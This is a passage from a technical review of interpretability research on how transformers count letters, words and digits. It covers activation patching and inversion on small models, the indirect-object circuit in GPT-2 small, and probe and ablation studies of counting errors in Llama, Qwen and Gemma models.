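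When outputs were added from the first layer upwards, the first layer's output at the target letter accounted for practically the whole effect, and adding the second layer's output at the colon changed almost nothing. When they were added from the second layer downwards, the second layer's output at the colon accounted for the whole effect, and the first layer's output at the target letter added nothing.

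This is expected if the count travels along a single path, from the target letter in the first layer to the colon in the second. Once the signal is replaced at either point, replacing it at the other has no further effect. If the count also reached the output by a second route, each patch would have changed only part of LD, and adding the other would still have had an effect.

One-directional patching would have missed this. Going upwards alone, the colon's second-layer output looks useless, although the whole count passes through it.

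The result also meets the standard for causal use fairly well because, on average over the whole test set, the patches moved the model's prediction from the original count to the count in the changed string.

### String length as a second clue

Changing one letter leaves the length of the string the same, so the experiment could not detect whether the model uses length. Length is a useful clue in this dataset, because a string with three letters before the bar must contain each distinct letter once, and a string with 27 must contain each nine times. For lengths in between, the average count of the target letter is a third of the length, or about 5.3 for a string of 16.

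Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the patching with randomly chosen strings that had a different answer and could also differ in length and letters. This time the path from target letter to colon did not explain everything. They identified three further sources of information:

- The position vectors at the target letter and the colon reveal how long the string is. The samples for the colon's second-layer output also had roughly the same length as the query, whatever the count.
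- The colon's head in the first layer attends evenly to all earlier tokens. Its output contains a rough indication of the length, of which letters occur and of how often they do.
- The bar's head in the first layer sometimes attends to a single kind of letter, such as "x" or "k", and picks up its approximate count. If that happens to be the target letter, the colon attends to the bar as well in the second layer.

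The model therefore combines an exact count with estimates that narrow down the plausible answers. The first experiment gave such a clean result that the estimates would be easy to miss. Patching can test only variables that differ between the two inputs, and a carefully matched pair keeps most variables the same.

The model also uses length as evidence about the count, so a count probe that picked up on length would not be entirely wrong here.

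### Two strategies for counting

Reading a count from the residual stream doesn't show how the model computed it. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied a related task in which a one-layer model must give the count of every token in a sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. They found two strategies, which divide the computation differently between attention and the MLP.

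In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens in pairs and gives weight to those that match. Behrens and colleagues construct a model that does this exactly, with the help of a special token at the start of the sequence. Suppose the vocabulary has 32 tokens whose embeddings have length one and are at right angles to each other, and let the start token's embedding e₀ be the sum of them all. At a token that occurs n times, attention puts a weight of 1 on each copy and on the start token. Adding the token's own embedding e gives

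h = e + n e + e₀,  so  h · e₀ = 1 + n + 32

For A, D and B in the example, the results are 34, 35 and 36. The count lies along the same direction for all tokens, so an MLP with a single hidden neuron can read it.

In inventory-based counting, attention averages the whole sequence without comparing tokens. In the example, this gives 1/6 of A's embedding, 3/6 of B's and 2/6 of D's. The residual connection then adds the current token's embedding. The MLP has one neuron for every token in the vocabulary, and each neuron measures how much of its token is present, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. At a B, the neuron for B outputs 1 + 3/6 − 1 = 3/6, while the neurons for A and D output zero. Multiplying 3/6 by the sequence length of 6 gives the count, 3. Because each token needs its own neuron, a vocabulary of 32 tokens requires at least 32 hidden neurons.

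Which counting strategy a model can use depends on small details of its design. Attention weights normally sum to one because of the softmax, so a "counting" direction shared by all tokens always gets a total weight of one, however many times a given token appears. A start token avoids this problem because its share of the attention can vary with the count. On sequences of ten tokens, a trained model with softmax, a start token and only two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. Without the start token, models with softmax came close to 100% only when they had at least as many hidden neurons as tokens in the vocabulary.

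Behrens and colleagues also fed artificial mixtures of embeddings to the MLPs of trained models. In the model with the start token, the predicted count varied with the start token's share of the mixture. In models that used an inventory, it varied with the share of the token the residual connection supplied. These results support the two descriptions, although the trained weights did not match the constructions exactly. It is unclear which strategy models learn when they are large enough to use either, and some may mix the two.

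The letter-counting model of Huang and colleagues looks closer to relation-based counting, because its first head picks out the copies of the target letter. If that head gave equal scores to the model's start token and to each of the n copies, and ignored everything else, the start token's weight would be 1/(n + 1). That weight falls by 0.05 between three copies and four, but by only 0.011 between eight and nine. This would explain why neighbouring counts are so close together before the MLP, but nobody has shown that the head works this way. The colon's first-layer head, however, averages over all earlier tokens, which resembles the first step of an inventory.

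InversionView should be able to distinguish the strategies. In the inventory construction, reordering the sequence doesn't change the attention output, but changing the count of any token does, so the preimage of that output would consist of sequences with the same counts for all tokens. In relation-based counting, tokens other than the one being counted could vary much more freely.

Under either strategy, the model needs its MLP as well as attention. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer models on the same task with four MLP designs, then set the MLP's output to zero. Accuracy dropped to near chance for all four. Splitting the MLP into several smaller networks, with only one processing each token, raised their measure of the count signal in attention from 0.572 to 0.722, but the model still needed the MLP.

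### What the readout depends on

The choice of distance measure can affect the result, so the researcher may need to adjust the threshold ε to suit it. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, normalised Euclidean distances are much larger than in the counting model, and a threshold of 0.1 sometimes leaves no samples. When Huang and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.4, they reached the same interpretations in the cases they examined as with cosine distance and a threshold of 0.1.

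It can matter more elsewhere, because cosine distance ignores the length of a vector. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divided GPT-2 small's residual stream into subspaces, which are groups of directions at right angles to one another, and read each one separately. In one subspace, almost all activations pointed the same way, but their lengths varied from 10 to 50. Cosine distance would put nearly every input in the same preimage, so the subspace would seem to contain no information. Yet a subspace with the same pattern four layers later had the largest effect in one of the paper's patching tests.

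Both measures also treat all directions as equally important. A later layer may be sensitive to a small difference in one direction and unaffected by a large one in another, as the MLP's effect on the count suggests. Reading subspaces separately helps. At one occurrence of the word "a", Huang and Hahn found the current token in one subspace, the previous token in a second, a position of around 118 in a third and the topic of the text in a fourth. With a single distance for the whole vector, an input would have to be similar in all four respects to count as close, or the largest differences would dominate the distance.

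The set of valid inputs also limits what the readout can show. Every string in the counting task has exactly three different letters, so all the samples would agree on that number whether or not the vector at the colon encoded it, and a researcher would have no reason to notice if it did. The experiments also don't show what the vector would contain for a string with four different letters or ten copies of one letter.

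Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with an attention head in GPT-2 small that seemed to contain almost no information. They suggest that the head may detect the type of sentence they were using. They had trained their decoder only on sentences of that type, so it could not generate other types for comparison.

Huang and Hahn searched about a million stored activations for close matches instead of using a decoder. This is easier to set up and allowed them to use ordinary text, but the search can only return inputs already in the collection. Some activations had too few close matches to interpret.

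## Names and positions in GPT-2 small, and digits in a transformer that adds

Huang and colleagues could compare their readings of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, with an earlier account of the model. Other researchers had already worked out which of its heads complete one type of sentence and what each of them contributes. No such account existed for the letter-counting model, which nobody had studied before, or for their other test case, the small transformer that adds three-digit numbers.

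### A circuit found by intervention

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with the two names in either order. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

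The researchers wanted to find the circuit for this task, meaning the subset of components that does most of the work. They started at the output and worked backwards with a technique called path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, it lets the change to a head's output reach only one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated.
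2. Give one head its output from the second run, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiver would now get as input. The receiver might be the final logits or the query of a later head.
3. Run the original sentence again with only that input changed, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) had the largest positive direct effect on the logits. At the final "to", these heads, called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Their queries depend on four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend from "to" to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first "John". Wang and colleagues call these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. The S-inhibition heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition at the second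 "John".

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John by passing on his name or his place in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence began "When John and Mary", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now leaned towards "John". When it kept the order but used random names, the difference only fell to 2.45. A simple sum describes all six combinations they tried fairly well:

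logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. The variable t is 1 if the name signal is original, 0 if it is a random name and −1 if it points to Mary. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Eight of them are backups. When the researchers removed all three name movers, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

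This circuit can be used to check the results of inversion because each head has a proposed role, and the evidence for these roles comes mostly from interventions and attention patterns, without a decoder. Researchers still use the circuit as a reference, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### What inversion reads from the same heads

Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer inversion decoder on 250,000 sentences from templates of the same kind. They then read each of the 26 heads at the position where it matters for the task.

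In one example, the right answer was "Justin". At the final "to", every sample in the ε-preimage of name mover head 9.9 had Justin as its indirect object, which matches the published account that this head copies the answer. When the researchers allowed the match to fall anywhere in a sample, it sometimes fell at "gave" instead. This makes sense because a sentence can also continue "gave Justin a drink", and the head then has to copy the name already at "gave".

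S-inhibition head 7.3 gave a different result. In its preimage, the names and their distance from the start of the sentence varied freely, but the repeated name always came first in the opening clause. Euclidean distance shows the same pattern. In one query sentence, Stephanie was named before Nicole and then repeated. Among the samples that Huang and colleagues show for this query, those with the repeated name first lie at distances of 0.186 to 0.331, and those with it second start at 0.476. Any threshold between 0.331 and 0.476 would lead to the conclusion that the head encodes the order of the names and not the names themselves.

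The table compares the two accounts for all seven classes, with Mary and John standing for whichever names a sentence uses.

| Heads | Position | Role in the published circuit | Reading by inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | final "to" | copy the answer | Mary |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | final "to" | lower the logit of the answer | Mary |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | final "to" | pass on John's name and position | order of the names; in 7.9 and 8.10 also John |
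| Duplicate token (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | second "John" | pass on where John first occurred | order in 3.0; John in 0.1 and 0.10 |
| Induction (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | second "John" | pass on where John first occurred | order; almost nothing in 5.9 |
| Previous token (2.2, 4.11) | word after first "John" | pass on the preceding name | John; in 4.11 also order |
| Backup name movers (eight heads) | final "to" | take over if name movers fail | Mary, John or both |

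Huang and colleagues count 23 of the 26 heads as agreeing with the published account. Wang and colleagues had patched all four S-inhibition heads together, so they could not tell which head carried which signal. The samples from inversion suggest that all four carry the order but only two carry the name.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, provide causal evidence for the same three variables: Mary's name, John's name and their order. For each value v of a variable, they averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average, which gave a vector u(v). They could then edit an activation a by exchanging one value for another:

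a′ = a − u(old) + u(new)

In more than 80% of cases, the model then predicted the same token as when the whole activation was replaced with one from a prompt that really had the new value. This result is informative for Mary's name and for the order, but less so for John's name, because there the predictions often agreed even without an edit.

### The three exceptions

Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are thought to pass later heads the position of the first "John", but their preimages had the name in common and not the order. The original evidence for their role was thin. Wang and colleagues had seen that both heads attend from the second "John" to the first. In layer 0, the vector at the first "John" is the token embedding plus a position vector, so a head that attends there could copy either. The researchers say they wanted to check which one it copies but ran out of time. Head 0.10 also attends strongly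 to the current token, which is "John" as well, so its output can be expected to contain the name.

The name may be there without much affecting the answer. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same place. This caused less than 8% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the position instead caused at least 88% of that drop. So inversion could correctly identify what heads 0.1 and 0.10 mostly contain, even if the circuit does not depend on the name from them.

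These heads do contribute something, though. With heads 0.10 and 3.0 already removed from the circuit, removing head 0.1 as well lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. The contribution may be a weak position signal that changes the activation too little to show up at a threshold of 0.1. Alternatively, head 0.1 may signal only that a repetition has occurred. That would fit with *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which suggests that the head responds to repeated tokens in general. Inversion could not have detected such a signal here, because every sentence the decoder learned from contains a repeated name. Wang and colleagues could detect it because they replaced head outputs with averages over sentences in which no name occurs twice.

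The same explanation would work for head 5.9, the head mentioned earlier that seemed to contain almost no information. The head is clearly useful, since removing it lowered the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.33 after Wang and colleagues had removed the two negative name movers. They had labelled it a "fuzzy" induction head because it attends to the word after the first "John" but also to words before it. We can't tell from this attention pattern what the head copies.

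### What agreement with a known circuit proves

When two very different methods find the same variables, those variables are unlikely to be artifacts of either method, so the agreement on 23 heads is decent evidence that inversion can find information that a model uses. It is weaker evidence that inversion would find everything, partly because the circuit used for comparison is itself incomplete. The circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For the worst set, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, which is nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

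Both methods can miss the same thing, as the position signal shows. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode the distance between the two "John"s, and Huang and colleagues describe it as John's position relative to Mary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the signal depends on the word "and". They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, including the two that contain the induction heads. Three features in layer 5 affected the answer, and they seemed to respond to a repeated name that had earlier come before or after "and".

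They then tested this idea without the autoencoders, by replacing the outputs of both layers at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. In one test, the other sentence had different names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. In another test, the sentence was the same except that "alongside" replaced "and", and this preserved only 43%.

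All the templates that Wang and colleagues list join the two names with "and", as do the samples that Huang and colleagues show from the S-inhibition heads. In these sentences, a name that comes before the other also comes before "and", so more samples from the same decoder would not have helped distinguish the two descriptions.

The decoder's narrow training also hides whatever else the heads do. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have at least two unrelated roles. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses. A reading such as "Mary or John" describes only what the head outputs on these templates.

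Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe another problem with using published circuits as a benchmark. They built an AI agent that explains the roles of heads, and compared its explanations with those of human experts. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorized the indirect-object circuit, including the numbers of individual heads. Some expert labels were also doubtful. In a different model, a head labeled "previous token" gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of the texts they tested.

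The inversion decoder can't have memorised the circuit, since it learned only from template sentences and activations. But a person still has to decide what the samples have in common, and Huang and colleagues knew what Wang and colleagues had found. Giving the samples to someone who had never seen the circuit would be a stricter test.

### The first digit of a sum

The addition model has two layers with four heads each, and its activations have 32 coordinates. It receives text such as "362+405=" one character at a time and continues with "767". Huang and colleagues trained it on three quarters of all possible sums, and it answered 98.01% of the rest correctly. The decoder's narrow training matters less here because the addition model was also trained only on addition text.

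The model predicts the first digit of the answer from the vector at the equals sign. In 482 + 273 = 755, the first digit depends on the hundreds digits, 4 and 2, and on whether the tens digits, 8 and 7, produce a carry. They sum to 15, so they do, and the first digit is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

The preimages show how the model collects this information. In the first layer, heads 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 each encode one or both of the hundreds digits, and together they always encode both. Head 0.3 encodes the tens digits, sometimes only approximately. Swapping the two numbers hardly changes any of these outputs, and their order doesn't affect the sum. After the model adds the four outputs to the residual stream, the samples still share the same hundreds digits, but their tens digits match only in whether they produce a carry. The second layer mostly passes this information on.

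No head reliably brings in the ones digits, although the first digit of some answers depends on them. In both 482 + 215 = 697 and 482 + 219 = 701, the tens digits add up to 9, which gives no carry by itself. The ones digits carry only in the second sum, where they add up to 11. That carry raises the tens total to 10, which carries 1 into the hundreds place. A circuit that has only the hundreds and tens digits can't determine whether the answer begins with 6 or 7.

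Huang and colleagues found that in every sum the model got wrong, the tens digits added up to 9. They do so in a tenth of all sums, and the model got 80.06% of those in the test set right. If it made no mistakes on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 98.01%, which is the observed figure.

The gap can also cause errors in the second digit. If the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, as in 982 + 219 = 1201, the first digit is 1 with or without a carry, so the missing carry affects the second digit instead.

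An accuracy of 80% is still much better than the 55% a model would get on these sums by always assuming no carry (45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry). The model was about equally accurate on sums from its training set (80.45%), so it had not simply memorised the answers. It must have some information about the ones digits, and Huang and colleagues occasionally saw vague traces of them in two second-layer heads.

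For the later digits, the model also has to determine which place it is predicting, because the answers have no leading zeros. The second digit is the tens digit in 755 but the hundreds digit in 1255. The first digit shows which case applies, because the smallest possible sum is 200 and so an answer that starts with 1 must have four digits. When the model predicts the second digit, its heads collect different digits in the two cases from the first layer on. When it predicts the third digit, only the second layer differs between the cases.

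### Two digits or their sum

The model usually encodes the two digits it is adding separately, although storing only their total could save space. In one example, a head's output encoded 2 and 5 as separate digits, and the activations for other pairs that add up to 7 were far away. The only exception Huang and colleagues found was again for pairs that add up to 9. Sometimes the preimage contained many of these pairs, such as 7 and 2, 6 and 3, and 5 and 4, so the output encoded only the total. They suggest that the model represents these pairs alike because they all need the same special treatment, with the carry depending on the ones digits.

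As with the letter counts, the result depends on the threshold. Huang and colleagues give the distances for one head in the second layer and the query 920 + 878, whose tens digits are 2 and 7. Samples with the same two tens digits, in either order, lie within 0.016 of the query. Samples with other pairs that add up to 9 begin at 0.030, and most are below 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.1, the output therefore seems to encode only the sum of the tens digits, but at 0.02 it would seem to encode both digits. The sample 926 + 889, which has the same hundreds digits as the query but tens digits that add up to 10, is much farther away, at 0.417. This makes it plausible, regardless of the threshold, that the model treats 9 as a special case.

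### What patching adds

To test the proposed routes for the first digit, Huang and colleagues created contrasting sums that differed only in the hundreds digits or only in the tens digits. They then patched the heads' outputs at the equals sign, cumulatively and from both ends, as they had for letter counting.

When the hundreds digits differed, heads 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 and one second-layer head, 1.1, had substantial effects, while head 0.3 had none. Head 1.1 had no further effect once the researchers patched the first layer, so it must get its information from that layer. When the tens digits differed, head 0.3 became important and the second-layer heads depended on it. Across the experiments for all answer digits, no head outside the proposed routes contributed more than 5.92% of the total effect.

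This rules out a second major route for the hundreds and tens digits through the attention heads. It doesn't show whether the model uses two separate digits or their sum, because patching replaces a head's entire output. It also doesn't explain how the model gets 80% of the difficult sums right. The experiments on the first digit never contrasted sums that differed only in the ones place, so they could not trace how the ones digits reach the answer.

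## Counts of repeated words in Llama and Qwen models

Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's open-weight chat model with three billion parameters, answers 14 when asked how many times "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples. The model may compute the wrong count, or it may represent the right count internally but fail to output it. Venkatesh (2026) argues for the second explanation in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, using probes, the logit lens and ablations in five models. The probe results are weaker evidence than they look because the number of apples in the probe's prompts always equalled the length of the list.

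### Ten apples

All five models are instruction-tuned, which means that their developers trained them further to follow requests. Venkatesh gave them three kinds of prompt:

- Ten apples, with a request to count how often "apple" appears. The right answer is 10.
- Nine apples, with "banana" in fifth place and the same request. The right answer is 9.
- Ten different words, such as "dog cat car red", with a request to count the words. The right answer is 10.

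Each list comes to exactly ten tokens in every model, so the tokenizer can't have caused the errors by splitting words. The models gave these answers:

| Model | Ten apples, spaces between | Ten apples, commas between | Nine apples and a banana, spaces between | Ten different words, spaces between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
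| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The models always output their most likely token, so ten repetitions of a prompt gave ten identical answers, and each cell comes from a single prompt. Small changes in wording can greatly affect the answer. Of the five versions of the request that Venkatesh tried on Llama-3.2-3B, two gave the right answer, two gave 8, and only the original gave 14.

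A model can output the right number without counting the repeated word. Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 for every list of 8 to 15 apples that Venkatesh reports, so its output for eight apples is correct by coincidence. Qwen2.5-3B correctly outputs 10 for ten apples, but it also outputs 10 when one of the ten items is a banana, so it may be giving the length of the list in both cases.

### Thirteen prompts and a linear probe

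For the probe, Venkatesh wrote 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples, one for each count. At every layer, the probe received the activation h at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Venkatesh fitted it by ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (n − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where n is the true count and λ was 10. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, many different choices of w would fit the data perfectly, because there are only 13 prompts and the activations have thousands of coordinates.

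Each probe learned from 12 prompts and predicted the count n̂ for the one left out, with each prompt left out in turn. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ (n − n̂)² / Σ (n − n̄)²

where n̄ is the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing n̄ scores 0.

In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was above 0.99 through the early and middle layers and fell to 0.93 at the last layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, R² was about 0.70 to 0.90 in the first eight layers and 0.96 to 0.99 in layers 22 to 26. In the two larger Qwen models, it peaked at 0.995 and 0.985, then fell to 0.86 and 0.84 at the last layer.

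The models that count ten apples correctly have lower last-layer probe scores than the Llama models, which miscount them. For counts from 3 to 15, an R² of 0.84 corresponds to a typical probe error of 1.5 apples. Qwen2.5-7B must represent its answer in a form that this probe doesn't decode well, and a high probe score is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly.

At the embedding, R² was −0.17, which Venkatesh describes as chance level. The last token is the same in all 13 prompts and these models use rotary encoding, so its embedding is always the same. The probe can therefore only predict the mean of the other 12 counts. This makes each error 13/12 times the count's distance from the mean of all 13, which gives R² = 1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17. Anything the probe decodes in later layers must come from attention, but it could be either the number of apples or the last token's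 distance from the start of the prompt.

Venkatesh trained a second probe on 11 prompts with 3 to 13 different words. Around layers 8 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, its average error was 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 for the first probe, on prompts that repeat "apple". Venkatesh concludes that the model encodes the count more precisely when the word repeats, which is the condition where it answers wrongly. The error may be lower simply because the apple prompts differ only in length, while each longer list of different words also adds a new word, which changes the activation for reasons unrelated to the count.

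### From 12 to 8 at layer 14

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers. Venkatesh applied the logit lens to the last token of the ten-apple prompt and looked at which number ranked highest. It was 12 when the activation entered layer 14 and remained 12 after that layer's attention. After the MLP it was 8, and it stayed 8 through the last layer. The right answer, 10, was among the top five tokens from layer 14 onwards but never ranked above 8.

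The number that the MLP replaced, 12, was also wrong, though Venkatesh describes it as a correct count. The lens also gives 12 at this point for every list of 8 to 15 apples that Venkatesh tested, and Venkatesh infers that the MLP receives the same input regardless of the count. That is hard to reconcile with the probe, which recovers n at the same layer with an R² of 0.997. More likely, the input varies with n in directions that the lens doesn't pick up. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, found both the logit lens and the tuned lens unreliable for numbers.

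Llama-3.2-3B fits the overwriting account better. With ten apples, the lens gives the correct 10 at the input to layer 26, and that layer's MLP changes the reading to 14. However, the lens also gives 10 at that input for 11 and 12 apples, so its readings don't track the count closely in this model either.

### Removing the block

If the MLP blocks a correct count, removing the MLP should let that count reach the output. Venkatesh set the output of the MLP to zero at layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B and at layer 26 in Llama-3.2-3B. In the larger model, Venkatesh also replaced the MLP's output with its average from the prompts with different words.

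| Apples | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, MLP zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the MLP never produced a right answer. It made the one correct answer wrong, changed the answer from 8 to 16 for the two longest lists, and made no difference for ten apples, the case the study was meant to explain. The MLP affects some answers, but there is no sign that it is masking a correct count.

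With the averaged MLP in Llama-3.2-3B, the answers now rise with the length of the list and are never off by more than one. This suggests that a rough count, or a rough length, can reach the output in this model. However, the replacement isn't neutral, because the model's own answer for ten different words is 11, which may pull the answers towards 11.

Changing the separator works better than either ablation. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between ten apples, Llama-3.2-3B answers 10, and its layer-26 MLP favours 10 over 14, the answer it favours with spaces. No separator helps Llama-3.2-1B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, only commas help according to the table of answers, but Venkatesh's appendix contradicts the table and reports that commas fail too.

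*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar repair on larger models. The task was to count the items in a list of 3 to 15. Qwen2.5-32B often answered an odd length with a nearby even number, for example 12 for a list of 11. Multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5 corrected about 20% of its errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words. But over the whole test set, the same change corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct answers wrong. The repair worked in only 5.5% of cases on Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. A late MLP can clearly influence a wrong answer, but changing its output this way is not a general method for recovering the correct count.

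### Count or length?

In Venkatesh's probe prompts, each extra apple adds one token, so the position of the last token is always the count plus a constant. A probe that used only position would get a perfect score. The lists of different words have the same problem. Of the three kinds of prompt, only the one with the banana separates the number of apples from the length of the list. Venkatesh did not train a probe on such prompts, so the study has no control for length.

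Ait Hou and colleagues used more data and stricter checks, but they still didn't separate count from position. When a model's answer was wrong, their probes recovered the right one 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. That comparison shows the result isn't luck, but the probes could be decoding position, because the right answer in this task is the length of the list and the common words used for the probes are mostly single tokens. A probe trained on lists of up to ten words also failed on longer ones, predicting about 9.9 on average.

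Probe accuracy can be even more misleading in image models. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy on simple synthetic pictures before the vision-language model has processed them.

A better design would keep the list length fixed. Every list might have 16 words, with "apple" in k randomly chosen places and words from a large pool in the rest. The last token would then always have the same position, so a probe could not infer k from position. But k would still determine the proportion of apples, so the experiment would also need lists of other lengths, with k and length varied independently. The researcher could also ask about a different word in the same list. If the list has five apples and three pears, the output of a probe for the requested count should change from 5 to 3 when the question changes from apples to pears.

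Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, ran the main part of this test on six newer open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They mixed k copies of a target item with other items and found that linear probes could read both k and the total length, along nearly perpendicular directions. So these models represent a count distinct from length, but it is much less exact than one might expect from an R² of 0.99. The models answered correctly in only 10% to 48% of cases, and for three of the six, the probe's rounded prediction was correct even less often.

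### Whether the models use the decoded count

Dai and Fan also edited activations for lists of identical items. Moving the last token's activation along the probe's direction, as if the list were longer or shorter, almost never changed the answer. When they replaced the whole last-layer activation with one from another prompt, the first token of the answer followed the other prompt in 20 of 20 trials for each model. Changing only the probe's coordinate never had this effect. The coordinate was decodable at the last token, but the models did not use it there to produce the answer.

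Edits at the item positions were more successful. Shifting the count at every item from the middle layers onwards changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. These three models seem to use count information from the item positions before forming an answer at the last token. However, the lists contained only one kind of item, so the shift may also have changed the models' representation of list length.

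*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (May 2026) places the counting failure in Qwen3-8B at the very end of the model. Probes recovered counts with an R² above 0.99, but the count direction was almost perpendicular to the rows of the unembedding matrix that produce digits. Retraining only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy at counting things mentioned in a paragraph from 13.7% to 60.7% when the output was restricted to digits, but accuracy was zero when any token was allowed. The retraining is only a limited causal test, because nine trainable rows applied to the last activation are themselves a linear probe, and their success shows again that the count is decodable.

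### Letters within words

Counting letters is harder in one respect, because the model receives tokens, not letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'p's in apple is". On 10,000 prompts split equally among answers of 1, 2 and 3, accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1 regardless of the word.

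Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words not used in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% in early layers for letters within a single token, and above 80% for the whole word at its last token. It was below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information seems to be lost by that point. This design is less vulnerable to the length confound, because a word's length does not determine how many p's it has. Length could still help the probe somewhat, since the researchers sampled words by letter count and words with three e's tend to be long.

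To find where the right answer loses out, they used the logit lens to track

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer)

on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention layer by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late increase came from the last MLP, at 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer. But the gap also widens when the wrong answer gains probability and the right one stays where it was. And because they selected prompts with wrong answers, the wrong answer had to pull ahead at some layer.

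Activation patching gave only modest support. Patching one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B lowered the preference for the right answer by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. No head consistently carried the letter count to the end of the prompt.

Venkatesh agrees with Datta and colleagues that a probe can often recover the right count when the model's answer is wrong, and that late MLPs help produce the wrong answer. Neither study shows that the model would have answered correctly without those MLPs.

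### Depth as a limit

For longer lists, the count itself may become imprecise. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) found that lower layers represent small counts and higher layers represent larger ones. If a model needs more layers to reach larger counts, its depth limits how far it can count. Hasani and colleagues later tested this idea on comma-separated lists of a repeated noun.

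| Model | Layers | 11–20 items | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 38% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 80% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 100% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 95% | 54% | 4% | 4% |

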